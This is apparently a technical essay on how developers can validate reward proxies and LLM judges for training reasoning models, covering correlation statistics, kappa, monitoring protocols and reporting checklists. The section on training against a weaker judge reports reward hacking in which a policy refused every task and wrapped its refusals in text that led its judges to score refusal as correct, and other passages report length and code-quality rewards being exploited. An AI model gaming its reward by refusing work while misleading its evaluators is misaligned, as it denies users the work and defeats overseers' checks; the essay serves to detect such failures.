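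A run of 5,000 steps with a measurement every 500 gives about ten points. With ten points, a Spearman coefficient of 0.99 means the two rankings differ only by one swap of adjacent ranks. If the points were independent, a Pearson correlation of 0.52 would have a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.87.

Checkpoints from the same run aren't independent, because each one starts from the previous one. Any two quantities that rise steadily over a run correlate at close to 1, so the full reward would also correlate strongly with the number of hours since training began. A high correlation across checkpoints therefore confirms that the reference rose along with the proxy, but it is little evidence that the proxy distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. Kim and Seo's evidence is stronger than the coefficients alone because they compared several rewards under the same conditions. The reference eventually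 fell under two of them, steeply when the reward was length alone and much less when the repetition penalty was added.

A correlation coefficient can be positive even after a long decline in the reference score. Suppose the proxy rises by one point at each of six checkpoints, and the reference scores are 0, 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6. Pearson's r is 0.30, although the reference score has fallen at every checkpoint since the second. Spearman's ρ is −0.14. An early jump followed by a slow fall probably explains why L · U got 0.52 on one coefficient and 0.05 on the other. It's better to plot both curves and report how far the reference score is from its starting level and from its peak.

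The choice of checkpoint also matters. For their other evaluations, Kim and Seo kept the checkpoint with the highest average reward, which is near the end of training if the proxy keeps rising. Under the length reward, that checkpoint comes from the period when the reference score was already falling.

The reference score can also rise while the model gets worse at other tasks. In their AlpacaFarm experiments, Kim and Seo tested the trained models on separate language tasks with precise instructions, scored by overlap with known answers. The starting model and the model trained on the full reward both scored 34.9, while the model trained on length scored 7.4. Training directly on the reference, StarlingRM-34B, produced the most preferred chat responses of any reward they tried but lowered the score on these tasks to 17.3.

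All of this concerns general helpfulness, and Kim and Seo say their study doesn't cover reasoning. A length reward also had a lot of room to help because the starting model's responses averaged only 126 tokens, compared with 243 after training on the full reward. It wouldn't have that room with a model that already writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning per problem.

### Accuracy before training and results afterwards

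The full reward got 59.5% of RewardBench pairs right, compared with about 50% for guessing and 70.6% for UltraRM-13B, a learned reward model. Yet on AlpacaFarm, the model trained on the full reward won 37.2% of its comparisons with a fixed baseline, while the model trained on UltraRM-13B won 34.1%. On Anthropic-HH, the model trained on UltraRM-13B did better on the same benchmark, by 28.0% to 23.4%. The product L · U · Q did worse than guessing on RewardBench but had a checkpoint correlation of 0.96.

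Weak accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't rule out a proxy. RewardBench includes many pairs that a crude formula can't separate, such as correct code and subtly wrong code. A chat model early in training produces different kinds of responses to compare. If its responses are short and thin, rewarding longer, on-topic responses without repetition may work well enough for a few thousand steps.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee good training either. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how closely the two are related. They made ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reversing different shares of the labels in the training data. Each served in turn as the reference, and the other nine as proxies. They optimised a policy for each reward model and computed

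$$\frac{\text{reference score after training on the proxy} - \text{starting score}}{\text{reference score after training on the reference} - \text{starting score}}$$

If training on the proxy gains 1 point and training on the reference would gain 2, the ratio of the two gains is 0.5. The Spearman correlation between this ratio and a proxy's accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies.

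In mathematics, the category closest to reasoning traces, accuracy on preference pairs correlated with results on prompts at 0.61 for best-of-n but only 0.15 for PPO. Wen and colleagues suspect that during PPO, training on one kind of prompt affects the others. Accuracy may predict even less for a hand-designed proxy, because the reward models in their study differed mainly in the amount of random label noise, whereas two hand-designed formulas with the same accuracy can fail on entirely different kinds of responses.

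One of their results goes against the advice to validate on traces from the policy itself. Test pairs written by the model they were about to optimise predicted the PPO results slightly better than the original RewardBench pairs (0.65 against 0.61), but predicted the best-of-n results worse (0.64 against 0.75). The quality of the responses mattered more than who wrote them. For PPO, the most informative pairs compared a very good response with a middling one, presumably because training soon moves the policy into that range. The policy's own traces are still needed, since only they show what the proxy will reward in the first updates. But this result is a reason to add some better traces from a stronger model, as a separate stratum, to see how the proxy ranks outputs that the policy can't produce yet.

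Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also found that existing benchmarks correlate weakly with the performance of trained policies. They recommend pairs of responses that differ in little except correctness, many comparisons per prompt, and responses from a variety of models. They caution that benchmark designs that tracked the degree of overoptimisation extremely closely were worse at predicting some downstream results.

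These findings are less bleak than the papers' titles suggest. A correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 helps a developer choose which of ten candidate rewards to try first, but it isn't enough to validate the chosen reward.

### Training against a weaker judge

Because the reference in these tests is also a model, training could in principle exploit its errors too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using two levels of judge. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9 and served as the reference. The weaker judges were smaller Qwen3 models trained to imitate those scores, and they provided the rewards for GRPO. Some of the weaker judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

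The table shows how closely each weaker judge agrees with gpt-oss-120b on fixed responses, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

| Weaker judge | Agreement before policy training | Reference score by the end of policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria for each prompt | 0.90 | Falls |
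| 4B, reasons, learned from scores alone | 0.85 | Falls |
| 4B, reasons, learned from the reference's reasoning | 0.86 | Rises |
| 8B, reasons, learned from the reference's reasoning | 0.89 | Rises |

Agreement didn't predict the outcome of training. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking, and the two 4B judges led to opposite results even though their agreement differed by only 0.01. Nearly all the policies eventually earned close to the maximum of 9 from the judge they trained against, so the training reward didn't show which ones were reward hacking. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the fall in the reference score, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

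The last two rows would easily pass the checkpoint test, because both scores rose together. But when the researchers read 100 outputs from the runs with the 4B judge that had learned from the reference's reasoning, they found that the Llama policy had stopped doing the tasks. In every output, it declined the request and surrounded the refusal with text that led the judge to treat refusing as correct. Rewriting the reference's instructions to warn against this strategy didn't help.

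A second judge, GPT-4.1, didn't catch it either. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts, ahead of several much larger models. More recent judges may resist this trick, but nobody can assume they will resist the next one, since the policy found this one by trial and error against a model much weaker than gpt-oss-120b.

The one visible sign of the exploit in the curves was that the reference score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. The exploit worked on the reference too, so its discovery looked like a sudden improvement.

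### Removing one bias and gaining another

Developers who find that their proxy favours long traces usually try to correct it, for example by subtracting a length penalty, and then check that the reward no longer correlates with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that this check can mislead because of bias substitution, in which a correction removes one bias from a reward but makes training exploit another feature instead.

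One published correction fits a smooth curve of reward against length on pooled data and subtracts it. In a test on five reward models, it cut the average size of the global correlation with length from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, where selection takes place, it left large biases in opposite directions on different tasks. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the four strongest models preferred shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference, whichever direction that was. On GSM8K, all five models preferred longer responses, and for the same four the preference was stronger than before the correction. With one of the five, best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points.

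In a second experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with GRPO on a learned reward minus a penalty of λ for every 100 tokens. Each value of λ was run with four random seeds.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Free-form accuracy (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
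| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and a developer who tested only length and multiple-choice questions would have been satisfied. But free-form answers became less accurate and slightly more confident. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence, since short responses leave less room for hedging. That explanation is less clear than the harm itself, because confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so most of the new overconfidence comes from the extra wrong answers. The harm is fairly clear, although the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52.

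They also prove that no statistic from a fixed validation sample can rule such harm out, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in it. In a simplified version of their example, the proxy is the sum of length, confidence and quality, all on a standard scale, and the correction removes length. If the starting policy's outputs follow a normal distribution and training uses a KL penalty of strength β, the correction changes the averages after training by

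$$\Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\text{cov}(\text{length}, \text{quality})}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\text{cov}(\text{length}, \text{confidence})}{\beta}$$

Both covariances are computed over the starting policy's outputs. If its longer outputs tend to be worse, with a covariance of −0.5 between length and quality, removing length from the proxy raises quality by 0.5/β, whereas a covariance of +0.5 means the same correction lowers quality by that amount. A validation sample from other models can look identical in both cases, so the proof depends on the sample not coming from the starting policy. A developer who has the policy's own traces and knows β could estimate the outcome in advance by weighting each trace by how much more likely training would make it. This estimate becomes unreliable once training moves the policy far from its starting point, because a few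 traces then carry nearly all the weight.

### A formula checked by blind comparison

Human readers can compare the trained model with a control, which avoids relying on a model's scores. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, did this for a hand-designed reward for Python code. Their library runs standard checking tools that look for problems such as unused functions, weak encryption and missing type labels, and sorts the findings by severity. With N_s findings at severity s, the score is

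$$r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1+W}, \qquad W = \sum_s w_s N_s$$

The weights w_s are 0.5 for a remark, 1, 2.5 and 5 for the severity levels in between, and 10 for a critical problem. One low-severity finding halves the score, and one critical finding reduces it to 0.09. The full reward is the sum of 0.2 for format, 0.3 times the share of tests that the code passes, and 0.5 times the quality score.

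Annotators saw pairs of solutions in random order, one from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the quality score and one from a control trained without it. They preferred the solution from the model trained with the score in 78.6% of 159 comparisons, with a 95% interval from 71.6% to 84.3%. This is better evidence for the reward than any correlation on old code, because it compares solutions written after training and the annotators didn't know which model wrote each one.

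The comparison covers only the Qwen model, whose code also passed more tests than the control's (0.690 against 0.567), so part of the preference may come from the code working better. For OLMo 2 1B, the smallest model, the quality score rose from 0.791 to 0.864, but the share of tests passed fell from 0.305 to 0.217.

The formula suggests a reason for the drop. A well-formatted stub with no findings and no passed tests earns 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70. A program that passes every test but has two low-severity findings earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/3 = 0.67. A model that rarely passes the tests can therefore gain more by writing clean code than by writing correct code. With one small model, the drop could also be due to chance, but a blind comparison of OLMo's outputs would have been more useful than another comparison of Qwen's.

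### Whether better benchmark scores validate the reward

Developers often cite a simpler kind of evidence, a rise in benchmark accuracy after training on the proxy. The debate about "spurious rewards", which began in 2025, shows how weak this evidence can be. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, almost three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from rewards based on the correct answers.

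This is surprising because random rewards favour no particular output, so the advantages average out to zero. One explanation is the limit that GRPO puts on each update. If a single update can raise a token's probability by at most 20%, a token at 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 can never reach it. The limit tends to favour what the model already does often. This Qwen model often reasons in the style of computer code, which happens to suit the benchmark.

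Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so in 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the experiment on newly generated calculation problems. Performance rose steadily with correct rewards, became unstable with random rewards, and collapsed with reversed rewards.

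Later work suggests that contamination is only part of the explanation. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that also found gains from random rewards in other model families and argued that the bias from the limit was too small to explain them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that limited updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with coin-toss rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the string. The paper proposes that the instruction elicits a skill the model already has, and that some of the random updates happen to strengthen it.

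The studies used different prompts, models and limits, so the question remains open. Whichever explanation is right, a rise in accuracy may come from the training procedure, so a developer can credit a line counter only with the gain beyond that of a control run. A good control shuffles the proxy's scores among the outputs in each group. GRPO then makes updates of the same size, but they carry no information about which output is better. If the proxy supplements an answer reward, shuffling only the proxy's scores shows what they contribute.

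The benchmark should be newer than the model, and the developer should repeat the comparison on a second model family. A model's failure to improve isn't conclusive evidence against the reward either. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Llama 3.1 8B gained little on new problems even with correct rewards.

### A monitoring protocol

A developer can combine these checks into a routine. The numbers below are one reasonable choice for a judge that rates traces from 1 to 5, but other projects would need different ones.

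Before training, the developer sets aside 400 prompts for monitoring and another 400 for the final evaluation, and writes down the stopping rules. At each of ten checkpoints, the current policy generates four new traces for every monitoring prompt, with the same settings as in training. The judge rates them without being told which checkpoint produced them. Monitoring the whole run takes 16,000 ratings, about 3% of the 512,000 needed to use the judge as the reward in the earlier example.

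For each prompt, the developer subtracts the average rating at the start of training from the current average. If these changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, their mean has a standard error of 0.05, so the developer can detect a change of 0.15 fairly reliably. Ten separate tests at the usual significance level would raise too many false alarms. If the tests were independent and each had a 2.5% chance of signalling a decline by accident, at least one would do so in 22% of runs. The developer can keep that rate low by using a stricter threshold and repeating the test on other prompts.

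| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| The judge's average is 0.15 below its best earlier value, and a repeat on new prompts confirms it | Stop and return to the best checkpoint |
| The proxy rises over three checkpoints while the judge's average stays flat | Pause and read the top-scoring traces |
| The judge's average jumps by far more than at any earlier checkpoint | Pause and read a random sample |
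| The within-prompt correlation of proxy and judge on new traces is no longer clearly above zero | Pause and look for a new blind spot |
| Answer accuracy, length or stated confidence leaves a range fixed in advance | Pause and find the cause |

Remeasuring the within-prompt correlation matters because a guarantee like the one Laidlaw and colleagues derived covers only the policy on which the developer measured the correlation. Some decline is normal because training makes the traces more alike, which restricts their range. A correlation near zero means that further updates on the proxy are nearly unrelated to judged quality.

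Someone should read traces at every pause and at a few checkpoints where nothing looks wrong. In the experiment with weaker judges, refusals were so common that reading ten outputs would have exposed them. Finding a fault that affects only 5% of traces requires reading about 60.

If the rules aren't fixed in advance, it's easy to dismiss a dip in the judge's average as noise and continue while the proxy is still climbing, or to stop at whichever checkpoint looks best and report its score. The best-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints will look about 1.5 standard errors better than it is, on average, if their measurement errors are independent. In this example, that is 0.08 points. The final evaluation should therefore use the reserved prompts.

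The evaluation should also use a second judge, made by another company and not used to choose the proxy or the checkpoint. Experts should compare traces from the trained policy with traces from the control without knowing which is which. If they truly prefer the trained policy 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. They should see the whole trace, because a preference based on the final answer alone would not show whether the reasoning improved, which was the purpose of the proxy.

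## How validations are reported and what a report should contain

Readers of a published validation can weigh only the figures its developers chose to report. Mei and colleagues reported several kinds of evidence, so their score, Evidence Gain, is a useful example to follow from formula to training run.

### Evidence Gain, step by step

Evidence Gain rests on the idea that a good solution makes a good worked example. For a question q and a trace r, the score is

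$$\Delta(q,r) = \mathbb{E}_{(e_q,e_r)}\left[\log \pi(e_r \mid q, r, e_q) - \log \pi(e_r \mid e_q)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, e_q is another question, and e_r is a high-quality reference solution to it. The first term is the log-probability that the policy assigns to the reference solution with the trace in its context, and the second is the log-probability without the trace. If the trace raises the log-probability from −210 to −204, the gain on that reference is 6. The score is the average gain over 100 references generated by DeepSeek-R1.

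The 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter policies each answered 3,000 mathematics questions eight times, producing the 12,251 and 16,910 correct traces mentioned earlier. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked each trace from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions (repetition, redundancy, logical consistency, relevance, rigour, clarity, completeness, and whether the answer follows from the reasoning), then gave an overall mark. The table shows Spearman's ρ between the overall mark and four signals.

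| Signal | 1.5B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Gain | 0.405 | 0.444 |
| Log-probability of the trace | 0.129 | 0.178 |
| Majority vote | 0.079 | 0.109 |
| Length | −0.147 | −0.161 |

Majority vote scores a trace 1 if its answer matches the most common answer to that question and 0 otherwise. If scores and marks were jointly normal, Evidence Gain would pick the better-rated of two randomly drawn traces about 64% of the time for the smaller policy and 65% for the larger. Always preferring the shorter trace would be right about 55% of the time.

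For the 1.5B policy, the correlations with individual dimensions ranged from 0.27 for completeness to 0.45 for clarity. Mei and colleagues attribute the difference to range restriction, since nearly all correct traces are fairly complete (average mark 3.99) but many are unclear (2.99). That is plausible, but a score that mainly rewards tidy writing would produce the same pattern.

Four human experts also marked 100 of the smaller policy's correct traces, using the same criteria as the judge. The judge's correlations with the experts ranged from 0.65 to 0.83 and averaged 0.74, about as high as the experts' correlations with one another. Mei and colleagues repeated the main measurement every 100 updates during training, drawing 100 questions and collecting new traces each time. The correlation stayed at about 0.4.

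Other developers could copy much of this. The baselines use the same traces as the score, the separate dimensions give some idea of what the score tracks, and the repeated measurement checks whether the correlation holds after the policy changes.

### Which claims these figures support

The best-supported claim is that, among these two policies' correct solutions, those with higher Evidence Gain tended to get higher marks from DeepSeek-V3.2, and that this tendency was clearer than for the three simpler signals. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the correlations, but they would hardly change this conclusion, because 3,000 questions would give a margin of error of about 0.03 even if all the traces for a question counted as a single observation. The measurements during training are less precise. Each uses 100 questions and at most 800 traces, which gives a margin of error between 0.06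 and 0.17, so a drop in correlation from 0.4 to 0.3 could go undetected.

A second claim, that Evidence Gain ranks the correct traces for a single question, needs a within-prompt correlation, which the paper doesn't report. All correct traces for a question have the same answer, so in the majority-vote baseline they either all match the majority or all fail to match it. The baseline's correlations of 0.079 and 0.109 must therefore come entirely from differences between questions. Such differences could also contribute to the 0.405, but nobody can say how much without a within-prompt correlation. Mei and colleagues have the data to compute one, since the average question has about four correct traces from the smaller policy and nearly six from the larger.

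The paper also doesn't analyse the traces on which the score and the judge disagree. Such an analysis could start from the judge's instructions, which include whether the reasoning would be "valuable as a learning reference" and list frequent uses of "wait" and "hold on" as warning signs. Evidence Gain measures how well a trace works as a learning reference for the policy, and its reference solutions are the polished text that DeepSeek-R1 writes after a rough draft. The score and the judge may therefore both favour polished prose, whatever the quality of the argument. Counting hesitation words would be a demanding baseline that takes little compute. The human check supports the claim that the judge applies its criteria much as people do, but it can't rule out a shared preference for polish, because the experts followed the same criteria.

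The paper also does not compare the experts' marks with Evidence Gain itself. The score is slow to compute, but scoring the experts' 100 traces would take only about 40 minutes.

Mei and colleagues also plot the average Evidence Gain at each mark from 1 to 5, with confidence intervals, and the average rises with the mark. A developer who wants to select traces by Evidence Gain needs the reverse plot, which shows the average mark at each level of Evidence Gain.

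The training results are encouraging but concern a slightly different method. Because Evidence Gain is slow to compute, training instead places a worked example before most of the policy's attempts. Mei and colleagues prove, under an assumption that they tested, that this amounts to weighting correct traces by a quantity closely related to Evidence Gain. The logarithm of that weight had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with Evidence Gain for the smaller policy and 0.82 for the larger. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.5 points over the same training without worked examples, for both policies, and the judge's marks rose too. This is good evidence that the method helps, but it doesn't show that the weighting is the reason, since training also exposes the policy to solutions by a stronger model.

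### Correctness as the reference

Some developers validate a reward without ratings of the reasoning. In *ARCHER*, Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve mathematics problems in labelled steps, with a calculator doing the arithmetic. Their reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, up to 1 for using the calculator properly, up to 0.5 for orderly steps, and up to 0.25 for resembling a reference trace, minus a penalty for length. They measured how well each part predicts a correct final answer. The table includes the AUC, the chance that a random correct trace scores above a random incorrect one, with ties counting half.

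| Part of the reward | Pearson's r with correctness | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator use | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Orderly steps | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Resemblance to the reference | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Combined reward | 0.68 | 0.84 |

These figures support the claim that traces with proper calculator use and orderly steps more often end in the right answer. They can't show that the reward measures sound reasoning, because a lucky guess also counts as a success. A higher correlation wouldn't necessarily be better, since a part of the reward that correlated perfectly with correctness would only duplicate the answer check.

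The last row is also puzzling. Before the length penalty, a correct trace earns at least 2 points and an incorrect one at most 1.75, so the AUC of the full reward should be very close to 1.00. Dixit and colleagues may have left the answer points out of the combined score they tested, but they don't say so. They also describe an audit in which a person names the main fault in a trace and then checks whether the matching part of the reward fell. This would come much closer to validating the reasoning, but they report no results from it.

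Their training experiments are more informative than the correlations. On GSM8K, a model trained on the full reward reached 85.96% accuracy. Accuracy was 81.74% without the calculator part, 82.18% without the part for orderly steps, and 84.12% without the resemblance part. On a test of 1,319 problems, the difference from removing the resemblance part could be chance. The other two differences are larger, but they come from single training runs and again measure only whether answers are correct.

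### Raw agreement and weighted kappa

Developers often check the judge against people and report how often the two agree. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, reports that its judge matched the human verdict on 92.67% of 300 answers and concludes that this indicates "reliable alignment with human judgment". How good 92.67% is depends on how many of the answers were correct. If the judge and humans accept the same share of answers, Cohen's kappa is 0.85 when that share is 50%, 0.59 when it is 90%, and 0.23 when it is 95%. In the last case, a judge that accepted every answer would agree with the humans more often, at 95%. *AMA-Bench* also prints the table of judge verdicts against human verdicts, so readers can calculate kappa.

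The choice of measure can decide whether a judge passes. For *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of situation reports written by language models, the project plan required agreement of at least 0.7 but didn't name a statistic. All four judges passed on raw agreement, but only one passed on kappa. Another judge's kappa was 0.762 on reports by professionals and 0.470 on reports by machines, so a single kappa could also have been misleading.

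*Reliability without Validity* compares raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges and finds raw agreement 33 to 41 percentage points higher on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chat responses. Mei and colleagues' judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, matched human preferences there 84.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.486. Chance correction explains only part of this gap, because 84.5% agreement would give a kappa of 0.69 if there were two equally common verdicts and no ties. The raw figure also leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them.

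For marks on a scale, many researchers use quadratic weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement of two levels as four times as bad as a disagreement of one:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between the two raters}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) reports both an agreement rate and a weighted kappa. GPT-4o scored how far an AI agent argued its way around a safety rule, from 0 to 5. On 300 records of agents' reasoning, its scores agreed with the majority of three human annotators 92.3% of the time, and the weighted kappa was 0.817. The judge of scientific formulas in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) matched the human score only 66.7% of the time, but 98.5% of its scores were within one level of the human score, and its weighted kappa was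 0.84.

Jiang and Tang's judge may disagree with the human markers rarely but by a wide margin. If "agreement" means identical marks and the marks have a standard deviation of 1.5, a weighted kappa of 0.817 requires the 7.7% of cases where they disagree to differ by about three levels. On their scale, three levels separate a 2, which means that the agent broke the rule through confusion, from a 5, which means that it deliberately argued the rule away, and their paper is about that distinction. If the marks vary less, the disagreements could be much smaller. A table of judge marks against human marks, like the one in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, would show which is the case.

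### Words such as "moderate" and "strong"

Jiang and Tang call their weighted kappa "almost perfect". The phrase comes from a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, who used "substantial" for kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 and "almost perfect" for anything higher. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites the same scale for a judge with a kappa of 0.71, which falls in the "substantial" range. Labels differ between scales. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies as broadly "moderate" to "strong", but Landis and Koch would call 0.88 "almost perfect".

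A comparison with human raters is more useful than any of these words. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the kappa between pairs of people was 0.76, so the judge's 0.71 was close to what another person would have achieved. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) builds this comparison into its test, counting a judge as human-like if the judge's average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801.

Words like "weak" and "strong" are even less helpful for the correlation between a proxy and a judge, because there is no second human to provide a natural standard. A within-prompt correlation of 0.3 may be "weak" on most scales and still make best-of-4 worthwhile. The global correlation of 0.90 in the earlier two-prompt example would count as "very strong", although the proxy ranked each prompt's traces backwards. Developers can instead report a consequence, such as how often the proxy picks the better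 of two traces for the same prompt.

### What each kind of evidence permits

The sentences in this table are the strongest that each kind of evidence can support when the developer has done the work well.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence |
|---|---|
| Global correlation with a judge | On this sample, traces with higher scores tended to get higher ratings from this judge. |
| Within-prompt correlation with a judge | Among this policy's traces for the same prompt, the proxy tends to favour those that the judge prefers. |
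| Judge and experts compared on the same traces | This judge rates such traces about as an expert would. |
| Within-prompt correlation of proxy and experts | Among this policy's traces for the same prompt, the proxy tends to favour those that experts prefer. |
| Correlation with answer correctness | Traces with higher scores more often end in the right answer. |
| Traces with deliberately inserted faults | The proxy lowers its score for these particular faults. |
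| Best-of-n picks rated blind by experts | Choosing the top-scoring of n traces improves this policy's reasoning by this amount. |
| Training run against a control, rated blind by experts | Training this policy on this proxy for this many updates improved its reasoning. |

None of these justifies the claim that the proxy is safe to train on. The last row comes closest, but it covers only one policy and one length of training.

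### A checklist with reasons

1. State what the proxy is for. A score that only has to reject broken traces needs different evidence from one that will rank correct ones.
2. Print the formula with its weights, and test the whole reward as well as the proxy. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) gives the reason for a similar case, in which several judge decisions combine into one label. Most of the decisions could be right while the way they combine is wrong, so the researchers validated the final labels.
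3. Describe the sample, including the policy, the checkpoint, the sampling settings, the number of prompts, the traces per prompt and every filter. Filters change the range of quality and can raise or lower the correlation without any change to the proxy.
4. Name the exact version of the judge and print its instructions, which define what counts as quality.
5. Choose the coefficient and any pass mark before seeing the results, then report the coefficient both globally and within prompts, with the number of ties. Otherwise, a developer can pick whichever measure passes.
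6. Give a confidence interval from resampling whole prompts, since traces for one prompt resemble each other.
7. Compute the same coefficient for word count and for any surface feature that the judge's instructions mention. A formula that barely beats them adds little.
8. Compare both judge and proxy with expert ratings of the same traces, and explain how several experts' ratings become one. In a study that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.
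9. List the faults that recur among the largest disagreements, with counts. A policy can learn one repeated fault far more easily than fifty unrelated ones.
10. Say which examples the developers used to adjust the proxy or the judge, and keep those out of the test. Jiang and Tang refined their judge's instructions on 50 ambiguous cases, and the paper doesn't say whether any of them were among the 300 in the human check.
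11. After training, report the reference score against a control run, along with the stopping rule and any runs that failed. Readers who see only the best run will overestimate the proxy.
12. Publish a file with the prompt number, proxy score and judge rating of every trace. Anyone can then calculate a figure that the developers left out.

### A vague claim written out in full

A developer might write, "Our reward correlates with GPT-class judgments (r = 0.4)." The following report could support that claim. The project and all its numbers are invented.

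> The reward is 1 point for a correct answer plus 0.3 × S, where S is min(1, k/3) minus the share of repeated three-word sequences, and k is the number of step markers. It is meant to rank correct traces for the same problem during GRPO. The starting policy answered 500 randomly drawn training problems eight times each, with the training settings. The validation covers the 2,460 correct traces for the 410 problems that had at least two. The judge, whose version and instructions are in the appendix, marked each trace from 1 to 5. Pearson's r between reward and mark is 0.40 over all traces and 0.24 within problems (95% interval 0.20 to 0.28, from resampling problems). Word count alone correlates with the mark at 0.17 within problems. The judge marked all the correct traces for 75 problems a second time, and its reliability within problems was 0.64. Corrected for random error in the marks, the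 within-problem correlation with the reward is 0.30. Two mathematicians marked four traces for each of 50 problems without seeing the other scores. Within problems, their average mark correlates at 0.18 with the reward (0.02 to 0.33) and at 0.55 with the judge's mark. In 19 of 50 traces with high rewards and low marks from the judge, the policy says it will check all cases but never does. The same fault appears in 6 of 50 traces drawn at random from those with low marks. The reward does not detect it. The developers have not yet trained on the reward.

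The full version still includes the figure of 0.4, but the relevant correlation for the stated purpose is 0.24, and counting words achieves much of that. The report also describes a fault that the policy could easily learn. A developer who wrote all this down would probably change the formula before training, which is a reason to write the report early.

### A minimum for small projects

The judge's ratings are rarely the expensive part of a validation. *Reliability without Validity* lists DeepSeek-V3.2 at $0.56 per million input tokens in April 2026, so having it read 400 traces of 5,000 tokens each costs about $1.10, plus a little for the instructions and the replies. Most of the cost is the time of qualified people. The full process may be far too much work for a student with one graphics card, but a small project can use less of that time if it also claims less.

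A reasonable minimum has five parts:

- the code of the full reward and its intended use
- the source of the traces, with every filter and the numbers of prompts and traces
- the judge's version and instructions
- the within-prompt correlation with its interval, next to the same figure for word count
- a description of what somebody found on reading 20 of the top-scoring traces

With four traces for each of 100 prompts, a within-prompt correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about 0.30 to 0.49, or somewhat wider after resampling by prompt. That is precise enough to tell a useful proxy from a useless one. Reading 20 of the top-scoring traces is a much cruder check. If none of the 20 has a flaw, the true share of flawed traces among the top-scoring ones could still be 14%, but a flaw that affects half of the top-scoring traces would almost certainly turn up.

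This minimum supports only the first two sentences in the table of claims. If the developer goes on to train, the next thing to add is a blind comparison of traces from before and after training, even if only one colleague is available to read them for an afternoon.
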